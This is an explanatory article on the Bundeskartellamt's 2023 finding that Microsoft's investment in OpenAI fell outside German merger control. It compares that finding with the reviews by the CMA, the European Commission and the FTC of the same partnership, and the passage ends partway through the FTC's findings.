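# The Bundeskartellamt's 2023 finding on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

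## The partnership and the German rules on notifying mergers

On 15 November 2023 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, announced that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was not subject to German merger control, so the companies did not have to report the deal and wait for clearance. According to the authority's press release, *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, or 2021 at the latest, when OpenAI was doing too little in Germany for the rules to apply.

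### The partnership up to 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. In March 2019 the non-profit set up a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested. The most detailed public account of the terms is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA left some figures and clauses out of the published version because they were commercially confidential.

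Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, a confidential amount in March 2021 and 10 billion dollars in January 2023. The CMA puts the total under the three sets of agreements at 13 billion dollars, which leaves about 2 billion for 2021. The companies rewrote their contracts each time. Their 2023 agreement on joint development and commercialisation runs for about eight years, until 2030.

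Computing power was a large part of what tied the two companies together. Training and running large AI models takes many specialised chips in data centres, and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to buy dedicated supercomputers built by Microsoft and host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

In return, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and sole rights to certain technology, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas). Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. The 2021 agreements gave OpenAI some commercial rights, and by 2023 both companies could market the technology independently, within limits, and shared revenue from it. OpenAI still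 decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

Microsoft had little formal say in running OpenAI. Its voting rights covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. A management company wholly owned by the non-profit ran strategy and daily business, so the non-profit's board had ultimate control. Microsoft could not appoint a director to any of these bodies. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had included a right to name a director of the non-profit, but Microsoft never used it and the companies dropped it in 2023. The public record of Microsoft's formal powers is incomplete because one other right under the 2023 agreement remains confidential.

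Microsoft's interest in OpenAI differed from an ordinary 49% shareholding in two ways, although press and legal commentary often called it a "49% stake". A law-firm note on LexBlog about the German finding, for example, says that OpenAI granted Microsoft a stake of that size. First, someone who owns 49% of an ordinary company normally casts 49% of the votes, but Microsoft's votes did not extend to OpenAI's strategy or management. Second, an ordinary shareholder takes part in profits without limit, but OpenAI was a "capped-profit" company, in which each investor could earn back a fixed multiple of its investment and anything above that went to the non-profit.

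The difference matters in German law, where a holding of 25% of a company's capital or votes is enough to bring a deal under merger control. The Bundeskartellamt gave no percentage in its announcement and based its analysis on Microsoft's influence.

### Merger control and its two conditions

Merger control lets an authority examine certain links between companies before they take effect and prohibit those that would significantly impede effective competition, typically by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Germany's rules are in the Competition Act (Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen, or GWB). Companies must notify the Bundeskartellamt of a planned deal and may not complete it during the review. According to the FIM-Portal, a German government information service, mergers are checked in advance so that the authority does not have to break up harmful ones afterwards.

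If companies go ahead with a merger without the required clearance, their contracts are void, and the Bundeskartellamt can order them to undo the deal. It can also fine them up to 10% of the group's annual turnover, though the highest such fine so far was 4.5 million euros, in 2008, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners.

Companies must notify a deal only if it meets two conditions, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019), the German parliament's research service. First, the deal must be a "concentration", meaning a link of a kind listed in Section 37(1) GWB. Second, the companies or the deal must pass a size threshold in Section 35. The list of concentrations covers links that can change how a company competes. The thresholds exempt the many small deals and those with little connection to Germany.

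The authority can review a deal only if both conditions are met at the same time. A company that gains great influence over a start-up does not have to notify the deal if the start-up is too small in Germany. If the start-up has become large a year later but the link between the two companies has not changed, there is no new concentration to review. Some competition authorities can "call in" deals below their thresholds, but the Bundeskartellamt has no such power under its merger rules, as Chambers notes. It therefore normally cannot review a deal later if the deal fell below the threshold at the time.

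German merger control can apply even though Microsoft and OpenAI are both American. It covers deals between foreign companies if the thresholds are met and the deal has an appreciable effect on a German market. The target does not need a subsidiary or assets in Germany.

### What counts as a concentration

Section 37(1) GWB lists four kinds of concentration. The wording quoted here was in force in July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment, and the same four kinds still applied in 2023.

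1. **Acquisition of assets.** One company buys all or a substantial part of another's assets.
2. **Control.** One or more companies gain the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over another, through ownership, contracts or any other means. The possibility is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. German practice follows the EU's concept of control here.
3. **Shares.** A company's holding in another reaches 25% or 50% of the capital or of the votes. No one has to show any actual influence, and passing from below 50% to 50% counts as a fresh concentration.
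4. **Material competitive influence.** This covers "any other combination" of companies that enables one of them to exercise such influence on another, directly or indirectly.

Material competitive influence is the weakest of these links, and the OpenAI case rested on it. It typically applies to stakes below 25%. According to Chambers, the test is whether the investor can influence the target's commercial policy and so affect how it competes. The Bundeskartellamt decides this case by case, weighing the size of the stake and what lawyers call "plus factors": voting and veto rights, board seats, personal links, options to buy more shares, access to information, and separate agreements with the target. These factors need not be based on a binding contract if the influence they give is real and lasting.

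Several features of the OpenAI partnership resemble items on that list, especially the separate agreements on cloud supply and licensing. EU merger control has no equivalent category because it applies only where one company gains control of another. Germany could therefore examine the partnership even if Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

Under Section 37(2), a new transaction between companies that are already linked counts as another concentration only if it substantially strengthens the existing link. This rule was relevant because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in three rounds.

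### The thresholds in 2019, 2021 and 2023

Section 35 GWB offers two routes into merger control. The older route, Section 35(1), relies on turnover alone. Section 35(1a) adds a transaction value threshold for deals in which the target's German turnover is too low for the first route. Parliament raised the German turnover thresholds once during the years of Microsoft's investments, in January 2021, so the first investment fell under the old figures and the other two under the new ones. The minimum deal value stayed at 400 million euros throughout, and *Competition Outlook 2026*, a survey by the law firm Noerr, still gives that figure.

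| Condition | July 2019 | March 2021 and January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all companies involved, combined (both routes) | over €500 million | over €500 million |
| German turnover of one company (both routes) | over €25 million | over €50 million |
| German turnover of another company (Section 35(1) only) | over €5 million | over €17.5 million |
| German turnover of the target and of any other company involved (Section 35(1a) only) | not over €5 million each | not over €17.5 million each |
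| Value of the consideration (Section 35(1a) only) | over €400 million | over €400 million |
| Target's operations in Germany (Section 35(1a) only) | substantial | substantial |

The turnover thresholds apply to the last business year before the concentration. The buyer's turnover includes that of its whole group, so Microsoft alone far exceeded the worldwide threshold. It was less clear whether OpenAI had enough turnover in Germany. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so if its business year follows the calendar, the relevant year for the January 2023 investment included only the product's first few weeks. The investment was therefore more likely to meet the transaction value threshold.

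Under that threshold, the "consideration" is everything of monetary value the seller receives from the buyer in connection with the deal, plus any liabilities the buyer takes over. A billion-dollar investment is well above 400 million euros. The last condition, that the target has substantial operations in Germany, is harder to apply because the Act contains no figure for it. Companies notifying under Section 35(1a) must describe the nature and scale of the target's German operations, and the authority judges whether they are substantial.

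Parliament added this second route in 2017, in the ninth amendment to the GWB, and Austria introduced a similar one the same year. The two countries' competition authorities then wrote joint guidance. In the 2018 consultation draft, published by the Austrian authority, the BWB, they described the aim as adapting competition law to structural change driven by technology and international competition, and closing a gap. The gap exists because turnover measures past sales, and a young technology company may have few or none while it gives its product away and builds up users or know-how. A large rival may still pay a very high price for it, and the price is then a better sign than turnover of what is at stake for competition. The GWB's rules on acquiring assets and control similarly extend to a target that operates in Germany but has not yet earned any turnover.

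The 400 million euro threshold applies only if the target has substantial operations in Germany. Without this requirement, a large enough buyer might have to notify the Bundeskartellamt whenever it bought a start-up for more than that amount, anywhere in the world.

### Case B6-34/23

Merger cases usually begin when companies notify a deal, but this one began after press reports in early 2023 that Microsoft was investing 10 billion dollars in OpenAI. The Bundeskartellamt then sent both companies requests for information to find out whether they should have notified the investment, according to *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2023* (2024), a review of the half-year by the German law firm SZA. As SZA describes the case, the relevant provisions were material competitive influence under Section 37(1) and the transaction value threshold. Microsoft had made the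 investment long before the finding, so if notification had been required, the companies would have completed the deal without the clearance they needed.

The authority did not announce that it was examining the partnership. According to the law-firm note on LexBlog, it was seemingly the first national competition authority to declare that the partnership did not fall under merger control. It published the result on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

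The Bundeskartellamt published its conclusion on 15 November 2023, but it is less clear when it reached that conclusion. The web page for its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) gives the "date of decision" as 23 September 2023, more than seven weeks before publication. The September date may be a mistake, because it fell on a Saturday, an odd day for an official act, and the press release mentions no earlier decision.

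The OpenAI finding is best understood as the Bundeskartellamt's published conclusion that it had no merger case to pursue. Calling it a "decision" can also mislead, because in an ordinary in-depth merger review the authority issues a formal decision that clears or prohibits a deal the companies have notified. Here it had received no notification, and it neither cleared nor prohibited the investment. The authority can also establish by formal order that companies must notify a deal, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) confirmed in *Meta/Kustomer* (2025), a ruling on Facebook's parent company and its purchase of the software firm Kustomer. It issued no such order for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

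The Bundeskartellamt's conclusion had little binding force. It imposed no duties on Microsoft or OpenAI and did not give them the protection of a clearance. It did not bind authorities abroad, which apply their own laws. German civil courts hearing damages claims must follow a competition authority's final decision when it establishes an infringement, but the Bundeskartellamt had established none. The authority also remained free to reconsider the matter. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that it would have to examine the duty to notify again if Microsoft increased its influence on OpenAI.

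The finding also left open whether the partnership was lawful in other respects. The Bundeskartellamt stated that it did not consider the two companies affiliated under competition law, and that their cooperation therefore had to comply with the general competition rules. Those include the ban on agreements that restrict competition, which applies to separate companies but not to arrangements within a single group.

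## How the Bundeskartellamt reached its finding

The Bundeskartellamt explained its finding in a few paragraphs of its press release. It first decided that the link between Microsoft and OpenAI was a concentration, then considered whether the deal met the transaction value threshold. Because OpenAI had become active enough in Germany only in 2023, the authority also had to decide whether that year's investment had strengthened the existing link. It saw no basis for assuming that it had.

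### How Microsoft gained influence without votes

The authority concluded that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI by 2021 at the latest. It did not list the facts behind this conclusion, but it noted that the 2019 investment was already part of a wider partnership that gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology.

An investor with less than 25% of a company does not usually have such influence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, an annual review of German cases, the test is whether the majority shareholder would probably consider the investor's interests as if the investor held 25%. The plus factors must give the majority shareholder a reason to consider them in this way.

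Those factors were missing in TPG/Techem, a case from August 2025. The private equity firm TPG was buying a minority stake in Techem, which meters and bills energy and water use in buildings. TPG also owned Aareon, Germany's largest provider of property management software, and had earlier dropped a plan to buy a majority of Techem after the European Commission did not approve it in an initial review. The Bundeskartellamt examined the smaller purchase thoroughly and found that TPG did not have to notify it. According to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* (2026), TPG had too few additional rights to suggest that Techem would take sufficient account of TPG's interests when competing. Wolters Kluwer reports that TPG received no special rights and that a cooperation agreement involving one of its portfolio companies had ended.

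The authority did find material competitive influence in two other cases that year. The energy company E.ON gained this influence over PSI, whose software controls power grids, without buying any shares. E.ON was PSI's largest customer and had signed an agreement with PSI and its new owner, and the authority assumed that E.ON could significantly influence how PSI developed the software. Lufthansa bought only 10% of the airline air Baltic but obtained rights in its decision-making. The two airlines also greatly expanded an agreement under which one leases aircraft with crew from the other.

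Microsoft's position in 2019 was closer to E.ON's and Lufthansa's than to TPG's. Its investment came with sole responsibility for commercialisation and a right to name a director. Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but this concerned the British test, which is similar but not identical to the German one.

The Bundeskartellamt had no need to choose between 2019 and 2021, because OpenAI's activities in Germany were too small in both years.

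### Why the two conditions never held in the same year

Each of Microsoft's investments was far above the minimum deal value, so meeting the threshold depended on whether OpenAI had substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt found that OpenAI's activities there "were not substantial until 2023". SZA attributes the change to the broad introduction of ChatGPT and concludes that OpenAI met the threshold in 2023.

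The conclusion for 2019 is easy to accept. The CMA notes that OpenAI was not commercialising any products or services in the United Kingdom at the time, and it is unlikely to have been more active in Germany.

Microsoft and OpenAI were already linked by 2023, so under Section 37(2) GWB the investment counted as a concentration only if it substantially strengthened that link. Without such a rule, an investor could gain a little influence over a small company and increase that influence later without review. Because the strengthening must be substantial, linked companies don't have to notify every new contract.

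The authority looked at how the contractual and economic terms of the cooperation had developed. It concluded that "it could not be assumed" that the link had deepened in a way relevant to competition.

| Investment | New or stronger link? | Threshold met? | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Yes, if Microsoft gained its influence immediately | No | No |
| March 2021 | Yes, if Microsoft gained its influence only then | No | No |
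| January 2023 | No | Yes | No |

The entry for the 2023 threshold is partly interpretation, because the authority did not specify when in 2023 OpenAI's German activities became substantial. Microsoft invested in January, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the activities became substantial only in the spring, the January investment would also have fallen below the threshold, and the question of a stronger link would not have mattered. The authority examined that question anyway, which suggests that it treated the threshold as met.

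The outcome depended heavily on when Microsoft first invested. If it had done so in January 2023 on the same terms, it would have gained influence over a company with substantial operations in Germany, and by the Bundeskartellamt's reasoning it would have had to notify the authority of the deal.

### Whether the 2023 agreements strengthened the link

Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI shrank in 2023. It no longer had the right to appoint a director, which it had held since 2019 and never used. German law takes even unused rights into account, so losing this one would weaken the link between the companies. Microsoft had also lost its sole responsibility for commercialisation.

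The authority's conclusion therefore looks sound if one considers only formal rights. The CMA took a similar view of the 2023 agreements when Microsoft briefed it in February of that year.

The economic side of the partnership is harder to judge. Microsoft invested 10 billion dollars in January 2023, more than three times the total of its two earlier rounds. As the CMA points out, a company can depend so heavily on an investor's money that the investor can influence its policy without formal governance rights. But a larger investment does not necessarily bring more influence. Microsoft's voting rights remained narrow, and OpenAI already had strong reasons to keep its main backer satisfied.

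OpenAI's need for computing power is probably better evidence of a stronger link. The CMA found that this need grew rapidly during the partnership. An exclusive supplier gains leverage as its customer's needs grow, even if the contract stays the same. The 2023 agreement also committed OpenAI to buying a series of supercomputers from Microsoft.

The CMA considered that Microsoft's control over computing power allowed it to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and had affected OpenAI's ability to commercialise its models and to work with some companies that used other cloud providers. One of the internal Microsoft documents the CMA cited on this point dates from July 2023, after the investment and before the German finding.

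The CMA also described two episodes from the first half of 2023. OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a software developer that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Apple approached OpenAI about building ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have eventually been content with a deal. Microsoft's wishes clearly mattered to OpenAI, but these episodes do not show that Microsoft could dictate what OpenAI did.

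This is good evidence that Microsoft had a lot of influence in 2023. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft's influence had grown since 2021, because the CMA published little about how the partnership worked under the earlier agreements. The CMA cited evidence from before the companies signed the 2023 agreements, but removed the details as confidential.

There is also a legal difficulty, because Section 37(2) applies to a transaction that strengthens a link. If OpenAI came to depend more on Microsoft simply because millions of people started using ChatGPT, then no transaction between the two companies strengthened their link. The case for a stronger link is better if the 2023 contracts themselves increased that dependence, as the supercomputer commitments may have done.

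The Bundeskartellamt did not explain in its press release which contract terms it had compared or how much weight it gave to the money and the computing power. Its phrase "could not be assumed" could mean either that the authority was satisfied that the link had not deepened, which is how SZA reports it, or that there was too little evidence that it had. The authority said the partnership had deepened in 2021, when Microsoft invested about 2 billion dollars, but did not explain why an investment roughly five times as large did not deepen it in 2023.

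The press release also omits Microsoft's share of OpenAI's capital. If the 2023 investment raised that share above 25%, the authority would have had to explain why this did not substantially strengthen the link between the companies. It may have concluded that a capped right to profits was not a share of capital. The public evidence makes it plausible that the link had not become stronger, but outsiders cannot check this.

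### OpenAI's German activities and the Meta/Kustomer rulings

The conclusion for 2021 depends on how much activity counts as "substantial". The leading case is Meta's purchase of Kustomer, an American company whose online software helps businesses handle enquiries, deliveries and returns. Meta paid about 1 billion euros for it, according to SZA.

In December 2021 the Bundeskartellamt issued a formal order establishing that the companies had to notify it of the deal. They did so under protest. The authority let the deal proceed in February 2022 and charged them a 25,000-euro fee. Meta challenged the order and the fee in court.

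The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled on 23 November 2022. *Meta defeats German regulator over need to notify Facebook-Kustomer merger* (Crofts and McNelis, 2022) described the ruling as the first interpretation of the new rules. The court considered the challenge to the order moot because the deal had gone through, but it cancelled the fee on the grounds that Kustomer's operations in Germany had not been substantial.

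Kustomer sold its software only to businesses, but the software processed data about those businesses' customers, including many consumers in Germany. The Düsseldorf court counted only the business customers, because they alone decided whether to use Kustomer. It then compared Kustomer's German turnover with its worldwide turnover and found the German share too small. According to the law-firm note on LexBlog about the OpenAI finding, this ruling had made it harder to bring digital mergers under German merger control.

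The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the ruling on 17 June 2025, in case KVR 77/22. It held that a target operates in Germany if its current activities have a link to the country that could, in general, create risks for competition on German markets. The target does not have to offer its service in German. A digital business meets the test if customers in Germany use what it offers.

The court also set a low bar for "substantial" activity, which must have an appreciable effect but need only be more than marginal. The right measure depends on the industry, and the court gave monthly active users and website visitors as examples. Turnover is generally not a suitable measure, and the size of the target's business abroad is irrelevant. In Kustomer's case, the court counted the German consumers whose data the software processed for German businesses, because access to that data could strengthen Meta's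 position in advertising.

The Bundeskartellamt's press release gave no figures for OpenAI's German users or customers, so whether OpenAI would have passed this test in March 2021 can only be inferred. The later ruling would help the case for review in two ways. First, even a German customer base that was tiny compared with OpenAI's worldwide business could be substantial. Second, if German businesses were already building OpenAI's models into their own software in March 2021, the authority could argue that their users counted too, much as Kustomer's end customers did.

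It is less clear whether German users of American software built on OpenAI's models would count. The Bundesgerichtshof expressly left open whether data processed for non-German customers counts, which it did not need to decide because the authority's order had not relied on such data. Clifford Chance's *German Federal Court of Justice Broadens "Substantial Operations in Germany" Test* (2025) therefore goes too far when it describes the ruling as covering this data. The point could matter a lot for OpenAI if most of its early business customers were American.

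The reasons to think that OpenAI would still have failed the test are stronger. The court required current activity, and in March 2021 ChatGPT's release was 20 months away. OpenAI had only just gained the right to commercialise some of its technology itself.

The Bundeskartellamt can review the purchase of a company with no product on the market, but the company must have operations in Germany. SZA reports that in 2025 the authority examined BioNTech's purchase of CureVac and Novo Nordisk's purchase of Akero, two companies whose competitive potential lay in drugs still under development. OpenAI's value arguably also lay in its research rather than its sales, but it had its headquarters in San Francisco, whereas CureVac is a German company.

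OpenAI's activity in March 2021 therefore probably still fell short, though this is less certain than under the Düsseldorf ruling. Even if it qualified, Microsoft would have had to notify the 2021 investment only if it had gained or substantially strengthened its influence that year. If Microsoft already had its influence in 2019, the 2021 investment would raise the same question under Section 37(2) as the 2023 investment.

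The Bundeskartellamt may also have judged OpenAI's 2021 activities by something close to the more generous 2025 test. CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds* describes the 2025 ruling as confirming the broad reading that the authority had already applied. The authority had appealed against the Düsseldorf ruling, so it had little reason to adopt that court's view here. It did not state in the press release which reading it used.

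Another Microsoft deal did not meet the same condition for review, before the Bundesgerichtshof ruled. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, an American AI company. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the authority could not review the deal because Inflection had only minor operations in Germany at the time.

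### Limits of the finding

The Bundeskartellamt did not assess whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI harmed competition, because an authority considers that question only after establishing that merger control applies. When he announced the result, Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, warned that large internet companies could use AI to consolidate their power further, but this was a general concern and not a finding about Microsoft and OpenAI.

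The lack of a duty to notify Microsoft's investment does not mean that the investment was harmless. Whether companies must notify a deal is a separate question from whether the deal is harmful. In Meta/Kustomer, for example, the companies had to notify the deal, yet the Bundeskartellamt found no grounds for prohibiting it.

Microsoft and OpenAI also remain subject to the ban on agreements that restrict competition, because the material competitive influence that the authority found Microsoft to have does not turn the two companies into one group. When the authority cleared Lufthansa's stake in air Baltic, it likewise warned the airlines that they remained separate and could not coordinate their prices, Wolters Kluwer reports. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the ban could apply to terms such as the exclusive licence and the limits on how each company may market the technology. The Bundeskartellamt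 did not rule on any of those terms when it announced its finding.

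## How the British, EU and US authorities treated the same partnership

Britain's CMA and the European Commission each asked whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger they could review, and both concluded that it was not. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnership without reviewing it as a merger, and later asked about it in a wider investigation of Microsoft.

### The British test

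UK merger law applies when two businesses "cease to be distinct", which can happen well before one buys the other. The law recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to influence a company's policy materially, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy without a legal majority.
- **A controlling interest** is outright legal control, normally through a majority of the votes.

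"Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to set and reach commercial goals. A company may create a merger by gaining any of these levels of control or by moving from a lower level to a higher one, but not by gaining influence within a level. The CMA explains that material influence ranges from fairly low to high, so an investor can become much more powerful without creating a new merger, provided it still cannot determine the other company's policy. Under German law, by contrast, any substantial strengthening of an existing link counts as a new concentration.

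Either the target's UK turnover must also exceed a threshold, or the two companies together must supply more than 25% of some product or service. If the deal is already complete, the CMA has four months to refer it for in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the CMA learned the material facts, whichever is later.

### Why the CMA opened a case in December 2023

The CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when the AI industry was at a much earlier stage. By the time the partnership became important, the deadline for acting on that investment had passed.

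Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, when it entered into the new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate. It thought Microsoft had probably held material influence since July 2019 and that the 2023 agreements had not changed this. The CMA would now have a merger case only if Microsoft's influence increased to de facto control.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggested that such a move might have happened. On 17 November the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as directors. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped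 down. Microsoft confirmed the next day that it would hire any who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, and that two directors would leave the board and two new ones would join.

The Bundeskartellamt had already announced its finding, so it could not take any of this into account.

The CMA began its investigation on 8 December 2023 by inviting comments. It was concerned that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could restrict rivals' access to the leading AI models and so harm competition in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for other companies selling computing power for AI.

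The CMA's investigation took 15 months, almost all of it before the formal stage. The CMA launched its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

### What the CMA found

The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It therefore found no new merger and had no power to review the partnership "in its current form". It had examined three possible sources of control: Microsoft's money and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's technology.

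On governance, the CMA found that Microsoft had few formal rights but was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management. It also saw instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence, though the published decision omits the details. Other evidence suggested limits on that influence. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 but gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised 6.6 billion dollars from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft itself.

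The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were unrelated to Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to hire him and his colleagues, but the threat to resign came from OpenAI's staff and executives. Altman also passed on Microsoft's views about the new board, but the CMA found they were not decisive. This reasoning is persuasive up to a point, but Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat more credible, so the two sources of pressure are hard to separate.

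As OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, Microsoft had more leverage than its formal governance rights gave it. In January 2025 the companies relaxed this exclusivity. Microsoft received a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could use another supplier for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. This let OpenAI join Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in infrastructure for OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software.

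The CMA found that Microsoft's intellectual property licence and the restrictions on commercial use also gave it influence. But OpenAI had launched products that competed with Microsoft's. In August 2023, for example, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its own business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI announced features that connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive.

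OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and stressed that it alone decided which models to develop. In a further submission in September 2024, it addressed Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers of influence. The published decision does not name the inputs.

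Both accounts warrant caution. At first, OpenAI had an interest in avoiding a merger review. By October 2024 it wanted to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over that plan to gain more influence. A regulator's attention could have helped OpenAI in its negotiations with Microsoft. The CMA had also obtained internal documents from both companies, so it did not have to rely on either account.

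### The effect of the January 2025 changes

De facto control means being able to decide what a company does, which goes further than the pressure that high material influence allows. The CMA considered that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with Microsoft's commercial objectives. But OpenAI had also found new investors, obtained computing power elsewhere and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. It probably could not have done all of this if Microsoft had controlled it.

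However, much of that evidence was recent. The CMA wrote that it reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing power. The companies had changed those arrangements only six weeks before the decision. The CMA did not say what it would have decided without the changes, and its wording leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier, such as in late 2023. The two companies could therefore improve their position by renegotiating their contracts during the investigation.

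Foxglove, a British campaign group, criticised the outcome, arguing that large technology companies had persuaded the government to "defang" the regulator. It pointed out that a former Amazon executive had become the CMA's interim chair weeks earlier. The CMA explained that the case had been complex. No clear line separates material influence from de facto control, and important parts of the partnership kept changing during the investigation, most recently in January 2025. Those changes did reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, so the decision can be explained without political influence. But the CMA removed so much evidence from the published version that outsiders cannot judge how close the case was.

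The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns. It has since investigated Microsoft under separate powers over companies with "strategic market status". In *The £1,100 lock-in*, Adshead (2026) describes this investigation as important for digital competition in the UK.

### The European Commission's merger check

The EU test is harder to meet than the German or British test. The Commission can review a deal under the EU Merger Regulation only if one company gains lasting control of another. As in German law, control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence".

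An investor has decisive influence if it can determine or block a company's strategic decisions, for example through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect a minority investor's money are not enough. Under the Commission's guidance, economic dependence can also lead to control if a very important long-term supply contract is combined with a structural link, such as a shareholding. This was probably the best argument for EU jurisdiction over the partnership, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft was its largest investor.

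The European Commission announced on 9 January 2024 that it was checking whether it might be able to review the investment (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). The check had reportedly ended by April. Stolton's *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter who said the Commission had found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction.

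Margrethe Vestager, then the EU competition commissioner, confirmed the result in a speech on 28 June 2024, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). She said that the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and Microsoft's observer seat had prompted the Commission to examine the relationship. After "a thorough review", it had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She did not explain in the speech how the Commission had weighed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing power, so its reasoning is even harder to assess than the Bundeskartellamt's.

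The result is consistent with the CMA's March 2025 finding. An investor that cannot determine a company's policy is unlikely to have decisive influence over it, unless it can veto strategic decisions. Microsoft's known vetoes were ordinary protective ones.

### The Commission's questions about exclusivity

In the same speech, Vestager announced further questions about the partnership under the EU's antitrust rules, which cover restrictive agreements and abuses of a dominant position and apply even without a merger. In March 2024, the Commission had sent requests for information to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. It now wanted to know whether certain exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors. According to Fortune (2024), it put the questions to Microsoft's rivals.

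Vestager considered partnerships between large companies and small AI developers generally good for competition, because they give developers the resources they need. But she warned that such deals can entrench the large company's position, especially through exclusive rights, and that a partnership must not become "a disguise" for one partner gaining control of the other.

As of June 2024, the Commission was still gathering information for this inquiry and had not accused either company of an infringement. The contract changes of January 2025 removed part of the exclusivity the Commission was asking about, but Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the API.

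### The FTC's study

On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, another AI developer. The companies had 45 days to respond. The FTC wanted the agreements, the reasons for them, and details of how they worked in practice, including any governance or oversight rights. It also asked what the companies had told other governments.

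The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study without a specific enforcement purpose. In a merger review, by contrast, the FTC assesses whether an acquisition of shares or assets may substantially lessen competition, and it can try to block the deal. US merger law can apply even if the buyer does not gain control, and the FTC can challenge a deal after it has closed. The obstacles that stopped the Bundeskartellamt and the CMA would therefore not necessarily have stopped a US case. The study did not test this, because it could not end in a clearance or a prohibition.

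The FTC published the results on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report by its technology staff. The staff said they had not carried out a formal legal or economic analysis or assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

Several of their findings concern Microsoft and OpenAI specifically:

- **Money.** Microsoft had reportedly invested 13.75 billion dollars, including 750 million in October 2024, and its share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at 92 billion. The staff knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership.
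- **Spending on Azure.** OpenAI had committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud services, so part of the investment flowed back to Microsoft.
- **Difficulty of switching.** OpenAI had to move its services to Azure after the first investment in July 2019, and it was apparently still doing so 17 months later. Moving away again could also be slow and expensive.
- **Personal links.** One person sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

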